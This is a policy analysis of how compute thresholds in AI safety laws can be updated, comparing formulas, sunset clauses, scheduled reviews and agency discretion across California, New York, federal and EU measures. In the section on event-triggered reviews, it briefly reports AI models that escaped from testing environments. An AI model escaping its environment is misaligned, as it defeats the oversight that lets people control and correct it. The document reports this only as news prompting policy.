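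The proposal is more careful about what to count. It would add up every computation that led to a model since September 2021, including earlier models that generated its training data. It would also weight operations by number format, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 and an 8-bit one as 1.0. The AI Diffusion rule had a similar provision for generated data. It counted another model's training compute if that model had private weights and more than a tenth of the new model's training used its unpublished output. A small model trained on the unpublished output of a 2 × 10^26 model would therefore exceed the 10^26 threshold, however little compute its own training took. Such details matter more under an automatic rule, because no official can step in when developers find a gap in the count.

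*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a forum post, proposes a yearly cycle. Each January 1 the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies that have registered their plans can begin. The regulator evaluates all models submitted by June 30 together, so finishing early brings no advantage. Those that pass can go on sale on December 31. If none passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. Models two to three generations behind the current size need no oversight.

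This rule ties the cap to test results, so unlike a plain schedule, it cannot raise the cap beyond what the regulator has found safe. Its weakness is the exemption for older sizes. The post leaves the yearly increase open, but if the cap rises fourfold and sizes from two generations back are exempt, an exempt run can use a quarter of last year's maximum compute with methods *g* times as efficient as last year's. At *g* = 3, its effective compute is three-quarters that of the largest models approved last year. At *g* = 6, it is 1.5 times theirs, and a company could train the model without telling anyone. Waiting three generations lowers these ratios to about 0.19 and 0.38, which is a good reason to choose three.

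In the comments, the post's author conceded that the plan doesn't directly regulate algorithmic progress. The author trusted regulators to control total compute and run agreed tests, but not to recognize a new algorithmic advance, and noted that algorithms lack the "cardinal structure" of compute, meaning that nobody can rank them by size. Another commenter worried that as models approached superintelligence, the regulator could always find some danger in them, and the wait for a model that passed could become a permanent pause.

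### Whether thresholds reward efficiency

All these designs share a problem that Dean Ball described in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Many laws apply extra rules above a certain size, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for banks according to their capital. Such laws distort some decisions, but companies generally want to grow, so few will stay small just to avoid the rules. Compute, however, is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason. Startups, academics and Chinese companies have few chips to spare, while for the largest laboratories a tiny saving is worth millions of dollars. Ball concluded that thresholds strengthen the trend toward efficiency that makes them obsolete.

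How much thresholds strengthen the incentive to save compute depends on what the law requires above them. At 2024 prices, cutting a 10^26 run by a third saved about $23 million with or without a law, and the cost of publishing a report is small compared with that. But avoiding a permit that the agency might refuse could be worth more than the saving on compute. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft did not make permits depend on compute alone, but Ball's argument would apply in full to a licensing law that did. Ball's position is consistent with this, since he would accept reporting requirements at the frontier.

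Developers who stay under the threshold by shrinking a training run don't harm safety, since they get a weaker model. The worry is about developers who stay under it by inventing better methods, because those methods spread and make dangerous models cheaper for everyone. *Rolling Thresholds* counts it as a benefit that a cap on compute rewards theoretical understanding over experiments, but raises the possibility that the cap would also lead to more sudden leaps.

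Ball considered raising the threshold with the frontier, which would leave under the law only the largest companies, which already test their models. He also considered leaving it at 10^26, which would eventually bring in much of the industry. He did not discuss lowering it, which he would presumably like even less because it would reach small developers sooner. But lowering the threshold weakens the incentive he describes to stay under it. Suppose a company cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 to stay under a threshold of 10^26. If the threshold falls by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, it passes 9 × 10^25 after about 35 days, and the company's next model of that size is covered. To stay below the threshold for long, the company would have to improve its training efficiency faster than the threshold falls.

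Tying the threshold to an efficiency index would give companies a reason to keep better training methods secret. Whenever a company published one, the index would fall, lowering the threshold for that company as well as its rivals. If companies withheld their methods, the index would understate progress. A fixed schedule is less accurate but does not create this incentive, because nothing companies publish can change it.

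## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A formula changes a threshold without anyone making a decision, while sunset clauses and scheduled reviews set a date by which someone should decide again. Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews have different effects if nobody acts by that date, though people often treat them as one idea. Such inaction is common in legislatures and busy agencies.

### What happens if nobody acts

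| Device | What happens on the date | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that lapses | The number expires, but the rest of the law stays | Depends on the wording: no model covered, every model covered, or a fallback number |
| Statute that lapses | The duties and the regulator's powers end together | No law |
| Review with power to act | An official decides whether to change the number | The old number stays |
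| Duty to report | An official sends advice to the legislature | The old number stays, even if the advice was to change it |

The effect of letting a threshold expire depends on how the law is worded. Suppose a law requires developers to get a permit for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that figure expires in 2029. The permit rule then has no threshold to apply, and probably no model needs a permit. If the law instead requires a permit for every model except those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and the exception expires, then every model needs a permit, including one trained by a student.

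A drafter can avoid both results by naming a fallback. If the law lowers an unrenewed threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, developers have a reason to want the regulator to decide on time, whereas they have a reason to hope for delay if the threshold disappears. The risk of a strict fallback is that a regulator who wants a stricter threshold can get one by doing nothing and never has to defend it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to write a new definition of the models covered, to apply from January 1, 2027. If it missed that date, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. This would have prevented a gap, but it would also have let the agency leave an outdated threshold in place indefinitely.

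Federal energy regulators have been working with the opposite default, under which rules lapse unless the agency extends them. A 2025 executive order told them to add sunset dates to many of their existing regulations and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose December 5, 2026 for a number of its rules. It sent a further rule to the White House for review in early November, and Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) suggests that its purpose is to extend some of them. Letting rules lapse by default fits the order's aim of reducing regulation, but it would suit an AI safety law badly unless lawmakers thought that an outdated threshold did more harm than having none.

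### The lapse of chemical-facility security

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) are an example of how the lapse of a whole statute can affect a tier system. American sites that held more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then assigned high-risk sites to tiers and approved their security plans. It screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 as high-risk. Sites moved in and out of the tiers as their stocks changed.

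The program depended on Congress renewing its authority, which Congress had done four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess (Axios, 2023). The authority expired on July 28.

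*The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that all the duties stopped at once, so facilities no longer had to report their chemicals or carry out the security plans that the agency had approved. Four months later, Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that at least 200 facilities had newly acquired dangerous chemicals that called for better security. The agency had been making about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. It had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against a terrorist watchlist, so over those four months facilities decided without that check whether to give some 36,000 people access.

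Murray was urging Congress to renew the program, and the figure of 200 facilities is a guess about sites that no longer report. The numbers for inspections and names are more reliable because they describe work CISA was doing until the program lapsed. None of these figures shows that the lapse led to an attack.

Paul told colleagues that the program burdened business and duplicated other agencies' work, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found some duplicate requirements in six of the eight chemical security programs it reviewed. Supporters of sunset clauses want old rules to be challenged in this way. But the Senate never weighed the objections against the benefits. The program ended because its authorization expired, although almost the whole House favored keeping it.

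It had not come back three years later. In September 2026 GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that the Department of Homeland Security offer facilities voluntary options for vetting their staff. The report also said that 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

A similar lapse in an AI licensing law would do more damage, because a developer who publishes a model's weights during the gap cannot take them back, whereas a chemical plant that drops its guards can rehire them when the law returns. The regulator would also stop receiving the compute totals and test scores it needs to estimate how fast efficiency is improving, just as Murray's agency lost its national picture of where the chemicals were. It would then have to set the next threshold with incomplete data.

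Congress often avoids a lapse by renewing a law for a few weeks or months at a time. A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks is now extended only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Short renewals keep the protections in force, but Congress passes them without reconsidering what is in the law. A compute threshold renewed this way would still be unchanged after ten years, even though each renewal vote looked like a review.

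### California's yearly report

SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, has no sunset clause but requires regular reports. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and advise the legislature on whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The first definition contains the 10^26 threshold and the third a revenue threshold of $500 million, but the department cannot change either one.

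An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025. If the legislature does not act on a report, the 10^26 threshold remains law. The section sets no penalty if the department's report is late.

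Under the statute, the definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." That seems to be a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow. It is also a reason to lower it, because Anthropic has disclosed that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

Under the section, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and match a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law. It must listen to academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that let a developer know before training whether the law applies, and that outsiders can verify.

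Compute does well on the first two of those preferences but less well on the third, because outsiders mostly have to rely on the total a company reports. Tests of ability do well on the third but less well on the first two. The criteria therefore favor keeping compute as the metric. If they favor any change besides updating the threshold number, it is better checking of what companies report.

As of early December 2026, the department had not published a report or any recommendations, though a report was due on January 1, 2027. Its public work consisted of a web page with the text of the law, a form for comments, which it says it may publish, and information sessions on how to use the form. The state's register of required reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates every January 1 through 2039 and showed no filing in August 2026.

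The department said it would review only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, which excludes any public comments on OpenAI's pretraining data, published in November, or Anthropic's disclosure in December. Its staff may still use both, because the law requires them to assess "recent evidence and developments," but nobody outside the department has had a formal chance to interpret the new figures for them.

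California's decisions are likely to influence other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

### A federal bill in which Congress keeps the last word

In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that includes both a power to propose new thresholds and an end date. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those who failed to comply could not release their systems and would face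 a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, either to raise or lower the threshold or to replace compute with another metric. The new definition would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed it, or Congress overrode a veto. Agency rules normally stand unless Congress votes against them under the Congressional Review Act, but here the 10^26 threshold would remain if Congress did nothing.

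That makes the Secretary's power only slightly stronger than the California department's duty to report. The Secretary would at least send Congress finished legal text that it could approve in a single vote, and the Department of Energy would have tested the models in question. But the bill sets no timetable for Congress to consider the text, so Congress could ignore it indefinitely. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to review the definition.

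Another part of the bill does require a yearly review. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The plan would have to include strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency," so Congress would learn each year how outdated the threshold had become.

The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If *g* stayed at 3 for that long, which is uncertain, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end. The end date gives Congress a reason to replace the experiment with a lasting law, and it seems sensible for a program whose stated purpose is to gather evidence.

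But the drafters put an end date on the program and not on the duties. On a literal reading, developers would still have to participate in a program that no longer existed, which would effectively ban the release of any system above 10^26. A court would more likely hold that the duties end with the program, because a law can hardly punish people for failing to do the impossible. Congress could make its intent clear by adding one sentence.

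### Twenty years of reviewing dangerous pathogens

The American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, comes closest to a tiered licensing system with scheduled reviews and the authority to act on them. Laboratories must register before they handle anything on the list. Under a 2002 law, the Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture must review their parts of the list at least every two years and can change them by rule, but the old list stays in force if they do nothing.

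The reviews have changed the list of agents much less often than every two years. The largest change came in October 2012, when the departments added the SARS virus and dropped several agents, including the bacterium that causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever. They also put about a dozen of the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola and smallpox viruses, into a new top tier with stricter security. President Obama had called for the tier in an executive order two years earlier.

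In January 2016 the health department proposed removing six agents from the select agent list. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock and that researchers wanted to study with fewer restrictions. A year later the department decided to keep all six. It removed the *Brucella* species in a rule published in December 2024, almost nine years after the first proposal.

Additions went much faster, and the two most notable came outside the cycle. In 2016 the health department added an unusual relative of anthrax that had killed great apes in Africa, placing it directly in the top tier. In 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Both times it used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented.

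So officials did not reach a decision every two years, though they had a duty to review that often. When they thought delay was dangerous, they acted without waiting for the next review. The slow removals suggest that an agency with the power to tighten or relax a rule will still hesitate to relax it, since a needless restriction burdens laboratories, while officials would take the blame for an accident.

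The two-year cycle has also done less harm than it would for AI, where a compute threshold becomes less accurate every month as training gets more efficient. A bacterium on the list is about as dangerous as it was two years ago, so the list is usually still nearly right when a review is late.

### How often to review

If a regulator sets a threshold correctly and leaves it alone for *T* years, the compute needed for the targeted capability falls by a factor of *g*^*T* before the next decision.

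| Time between decisions | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 |

At *g* = 6, the required compute falls 36-fold between decisions on a two-year cycle like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The annual September review in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would limit the fall between reviews to 6-fold, if it covered the compute threshold.

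The slower estimates make long review cycles look better than they are. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 will work only if the state keeps updating its definition, but it assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate (a *g* of about 1.7), even a two-year cycle allows less than threefold drift.

The table also assumes that a decision takes effect at once. If it takes *L* years to turn evidence into a binding threshold, the threshold will be off by a factor of *g*^(*T* + *L*) just before the next one replaces it. California's cycle is nominally yearly, but comments closed in June 2026, the report is due in January 2027, and a bill passed in the ordinary way that year would take effect in January 2028. In the 19 months after comments closed, required compute would have fallen 5.7-fold at *g* = 3, or 17-fold at *g* = 6. If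 the legislature acted on the next report just as promptly, the threshold would stay in force until January 2029, when the factors would be 17 and about 100. A yearly report that goes through a legislature is thus slower than a two-year review by an agency that can act quickly.

Shortening the review cycle helps up to a point. To keep the drift below a factor of three, a regulator would need to decide every 12 months at *g* = 3 and about every seven months at *g* = 6, with no delay. Federal rulemaking often takes longer than that. An agency on a six-month cycle would start each review before finishing the last, and companies planning a training run would not know which threshold would apply when it ended.

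The evidence doesn't improve that fast either. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of *g* ranges from 1.8 to 5.3, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 over six months. Two companies using the same chips for the same time can report totals that differ by more than that because they use different number formats. Developers would have to follow every half-yearly change, even though most would be too small to distinguish from these reporting differences.

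Slow reviews are better used to correct a schedule of threshold reductions than to update a fixed threshold. Suppose the law lowers the threshold by a factor of 4.24 each year and the regulator reviews that rate every two years. If training efficiency actually improves by a factor of 3 or 6 each year, the threshold will be off by a factor of 2 at the first review, whereas a fixed threshold would be off by a factor of 9 or 36. The regulator then resets the threshold and picks a new rate. If it misses the review, the threshold keeps falling at the old rate, which is much safer than leaving it fixed. The threshold could still be badly wrong after several missed reviews, so the schedule needs a floor and some way to stop it.

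### Reviews triggered by events

Efficiency can also jump between scheduled reviews, as it did when developers adopted transformers. A law can require extra reviews when specified events occur.

California went through an unplanned review in 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom gave the order in September amid alarm about AI models that had escaped from testing environments. Two months later, a state report written with outside experts recommended mandatory standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that by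 early December the attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development.

All this took less time than the Department of Technology has had for its first report on three definitions. Responding to an incident is also different from reviewing a threshold. Officials want to know how to prevent another incident like it, and few will ask whether 10^26 is still the right number. If the state did adopt standards for every AI company, the threshold would matter less, because it would only decide which companies have extra duties.

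An incident is a poor trigger for revising a threshold because the dangerous model already exists by then. Test results come earlier, so a law could require a review when a model trained below the threshold scores as high on a test of dangerous abilities as the models the threshold was meant to cover. Anthropic's disclosure would probably have met a similar condition based on general ability, but it was voluntary. Developers below the threshold have no duty to report, so a government institute would have to test their models, and could test only those it can access.

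The regulator also needs a deadline for acting once the condition is met, or the trigger only starts a discussion. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 and an institute finds that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations has reached the dangerous level. The law could give the regulator 90 days to publish a decision and lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25 for a year if it misses the deadline. In 90 days, required compute falls by a factor of about 1.3 at *g* = 3 and 1.6 at *g* = 6, so the delay does little harm. A single faulty test could extend the law to many developers whose models are harmless, so the regulator should have to repeat the test before the 90 days begin.

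## Revision at an agency's discretion

A regulator with discretion over a threshold can respond to evidence that the legislature didn't foresee, which a formula can't do. But the regulator can also leave an outdated threshold in place for years, or change it for a bad reason.

### From evidence to a binding number

Suppose a US agency has the power to move a 10^26 FLOP threshold up or down. Its staff gather evidence, such as developers' reported compute totals, scores on tests of dangerous abilities and outside estimates of the efficiency factor, *g*. They then write a proposed rule explaining the number they chose. If the rule is significant, they also estimate its costs and benefits, and a White House office can take up to 90 days to review it. The agency then publishes the proposal, usually allows 30 to 60 days for comments, answers the important ones and sends the final rule back for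 another White House review. The final rule normally can't take effect for at least 30 days, or 60 if it is a major one.

| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence and choosing a number | 3 months | 12 months |
| Writing the proposal, with White House review | 3 months | 12 months |
| Public comments | 1 month | 2 months |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule, with a second review | 4 months | 16 months |
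| Waiting for the rule to take effect | 1 month | 6 months |
| Total | 1 year | 4 years |

These durations are rough estimates, but slow rulemaking is common. In 2009 the GAO examined 16 federal rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to finish them, with a range of about one year to nearly fourteen.

In the quick case, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold between the first evidence and the effective date if *g* = 3, and sixfold if *g* = 6. In the slow case, it falls 81-fold if *g* = 3 and about 1,300-fold if *g* = 6, so the new threshold would be badly out of date when it took effect.

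An agency can allow for the delay by setting the threshold for the date the rule takes effect. If it expects the process to take 18 months and *g* is 3, it can divide the threshold its evidence supports by 5.2. It can also put several thresholds into one rule, for example 3 × 10^25 for the first year, 10^25 for the second and 3 × 10^24 for the third, so that one round of comments covers three years of revisions. But if new evidence points to a number far from the proposal, the agency may have to ask for comments again, which gives it a reason to adopt a number it no longer thinks is right.

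In an emergency, an agency can issue an interim final rule without first taking public comments, as the Department of Health and Human Services did when it added a relative of anthrax to its list of dangerous pathogens. The agency needs good cause to do this, and expected efficiency gains would be unlikely to qualify.

### Surprises and new metrics

Suppose a law lowers its threshold by a factor of 4.24 a year, and a new training method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a tenth. The schedule accounts only for ordinary progress, so the threshold stays ten times too high until someone intervenes. A threshold indexed to measured efficiency would fall only after somebody measured the change, and the inventor might keep the method secret. An agency with discretion to revise the threshold could lower it in response to a confidential filing or a tip from an employee.

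Surprises can also justify a higher threshold. If every company that makes DNA to order began screening its customers reliably, a model's advice on building a virus would become less dangerous. A formula based on compute would not reflect that change, but an official could take it into account.

Discretion may matter most when the metric stops working. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

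Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

The part in brackets is the model's loss. A model that gives four successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a legal limit would apply to models whose perplexity falls below a set figure.

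A limit based on perplexity appeals to regulators because better training methods don't make it out of date. Two models with the same perplexity predict equally well, even if one took ten times as much compute to train as the other.

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could game the test by leaving some kinds of text out of pre-training and teaching the model that material afterwards. The test would then understate how well the finished model predicts text. Reinforcement learning would also help a developer stay under the limit, since it can add ability without improving prediction, as it did for OpenAI's o3.

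Models divide text into pieces of different lengths, so a regulator would also have to convert every perplexity score to a common unit, such as loss per character. Before training, a developer can budget compute exactly but can only forecast perplexity.

Replacing compute with perplexity in a licensing law would therefore be a mistake, but using both seems more promising. A law could cover any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model whose perplexity on a secret text sample, held by a government testing institute, fell below a set figure. The perplexity test would catch some efficient models that the compute threshold misses, and a developer trying to avoid it would have to manipulate its model's score on text it couldn't see.

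Few regulators could replace compute with another metric, because most statutes let them revise only the number. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not replace it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would allow a new metric, but only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

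### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more discretion. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. Delegated acts are binding measures by which the Commission changes details of a law, using a power the legislators have given it.

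The Commission could therefore add perplexity as an indicator of high impact capabilities. It probably couldn't drop compute, because its power is to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks, and the presumption itself is in the statute.

The Commission must act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art." The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change, but leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. If "the state of the art" means the leading current models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the aim is to keep covering models with high impact capabilities, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it.

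Article 97 of the AI Act sets out how the Commission can change the threshold. The Commission consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. After adopting the change, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can only accept or reject the new threshold, not amend it.

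If the Commission spent three to six months preparing an act, the whole process would take roughly seven to thirteen months. The act would take effect if nobody opposed it, whereas a proposal under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would need Congress to act. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

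The Commission appears not to have used this power. Its copy of Article 51, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still contains 10^25 and shows no amendment, and there was no sign of one by early December. An act adopted after the beginning of September would still have been in its first three months of scrutiny then.

Governments, experts and industry all wanted the threshold revised. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. That November, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that a package of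 amendments to the Act had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

An internal document on the Commission's priorities for 2026 included the review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, found that the Commission had put off the criteria for designating particular models as systemic risks. That delay matters if the threshold isn't moving, because designation can cover small but dangerous models. The Commission can still designate a model under the criteria already in the Act's annex.

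Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models looked likely to pass it within months.

There is a decent case for leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which legislators settled on at the end of 2023. At *g* = 3, methods have since improved 27-fold, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is about as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 then. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have exempted models far stronger than any the legislators knew. France, Germany and CCIA asked for a change that would have narrowed the law's coverage, and a regulator that wanted the threshold to track a fixed level of capability was right to resist.

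Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission resisted for that reason or neglected the question, because Article 51(3) sets no date for a review and doesn't require the Commission to explain a decision to do nothing. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it would require the Under Secretary to publish each determination and its basis.

### What California and New York would let an agency change

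Two accounts of California's vetoed SB 1047 differ on whether its compute thresholds could be updated. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the state's Government Operations Agency "may update the computational thresholds" after 2027, though not the monetary ones. In its 2025 comments on California policy, LawAI called updating "notably absent from the final draft", apart from an adjustment for inflation.

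The text that both chambers passed supports the summary and goes further. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the agency "shall issue regulations" to update two compute thresholds, 10^26 for training a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning an existing one, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation before it took effect. LawAI's description of the bill was wrong.

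A cost requirement limited what the agency could have achieved by lowering the compute threshold. To be covered, a new model had to exceed the threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still not have been covered, because its compute would have cost only about $14 million.

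The exact figure is uncertain because cloud customers may pay more than those prices, but the cost test would have excluded nearly every model far below 10^26. It would also have exempted models trained with more compute each year, because the dollar amount rose with inflation while computing got cheaper. The agency could legally have moved its main threshold in either direction, but only an increase would have made much difference.

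New York's regulator can recommend changes to the state's compute threshold but probably can't make them itself. A bill amending the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the 10^26 figure in the statute's definition of "frontier model". The bill creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider extra reporting and publication requirements. The rulemaking section doesn't mention the definitions, and a power to implement a law doesn't ordinarily include a power to change its definitions. The office can recommend changes in a yearly report to the governor and legislators, the first of which is due on January 1, 2028.

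The office's power over reporting might still partly make up for an outdated threshold. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 is already a frontier developer, so the office could perhaps require it to report on its smaller, more efficient models too. Developers would argue that the act covers only frontier models, and they might win. Either way, a company with no model above the threshold would remain outside the law.

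| Law or bill | Who can act | What can change | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Compute threshold; added benchmarks and indicators | Either | Parliament or Council can object |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Two compute thresholds | Either on paper, mostly upward in effect | Board of Frontier Models must approve |
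| RAISE Act (amending bill) | Legislature, on the office's advice | Anything | Either | Ordinary legislation |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Compute threshold and dollar amounts | Upward | Public comments and a 180-day wait |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Secretary of Energy proposes | The whole definition, including the metric | Either | Congress must approve |

### Risks of discretion and how to limit them

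LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and names three obstacles to it. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and a state agency may not know enough to do the job. LawAI proposes safeguards against all three, some of which also help against inaction, favoritism, and capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

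| Risk | Safeguard from LawAI's list | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes | Reviews at predictable intervals, with notice and consistent timelines | Emergencies don't follow a calendar |
| Overreach | A purpose clause that limits future updates | Someone has to interpret the clause |
| Capture | Listed data and criteria, with public input | Companies supply most of the data |
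| Favoritism | Listed criteria and a set procedure | A number can meet the criteria and still suit one company |
| Inaction | Periodic reviews, and capacity to update between them | A review can end with no change |
| Weak capacity | A competent updater with staff, data and expert advice | The legislature has to pay for it |

A purpose clause states in the statute what the threshold is for. One of LawAI's samples would let an agency extend a law only to models that are the most advanced to date in some domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. This would stop a law about catastrophes from spreading to ordinary chatbots. The part about advanced models is too broad, though, because a small model could be the best at something harmless, such as forecasting rainfall. Drafters worried about overreach should keep the part about harm and drop the part about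 advanced models.

LawAI's other sample directs the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk." That would fix the fault thezvi found in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which has a yearly review but never requires the agency to relax an unnecessary threshold. It would also preserve the center's caution, because the agency could keep a model covered when in doubt.

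A purpose clause offers less protection against regulatory capture. A few laboratories know how much compute they used to train their models and what the models can do, and a regulator who relies on them will tend to see the problem as they do. The best protection is evidence from other sources. LawAI wants the statute to specify the data that an agency must consider, and drafters could include test results from a public institute and estimates from independent researchers. An agency that ignored this evidence would at least have to explain why.

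Rules about who serves can also help. SB 1047 reserved one of the board's nine seats for a member of the AI industry, and others for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons. It also barred anyone with a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would presumably have come from a company too small for the law to cover.

Favoritism is harder to detect, because a threshold that looks neutral can separate two rivals. Suppose one company's best model took 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP and its competitor's took 3.2 × 10^26. An agency that raised the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 would exempt the first company but not the second. France and Germany had a similar but milder motive for their request to the Commission, which was to help their own firms.

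LawAI recommends limiting the options for future updates, mainly to prevent surprise and overreach. Such limits would also make favoritism harder. For instance, if a statute allowed only powers of ten, an official could not fit the number to a particular company. The threshold would be less precise, since even the best number allowed could be about three times too high or too low. That is about the size of a year's error at *g* = 3, and seems worth accepting where trust in the agency is low.

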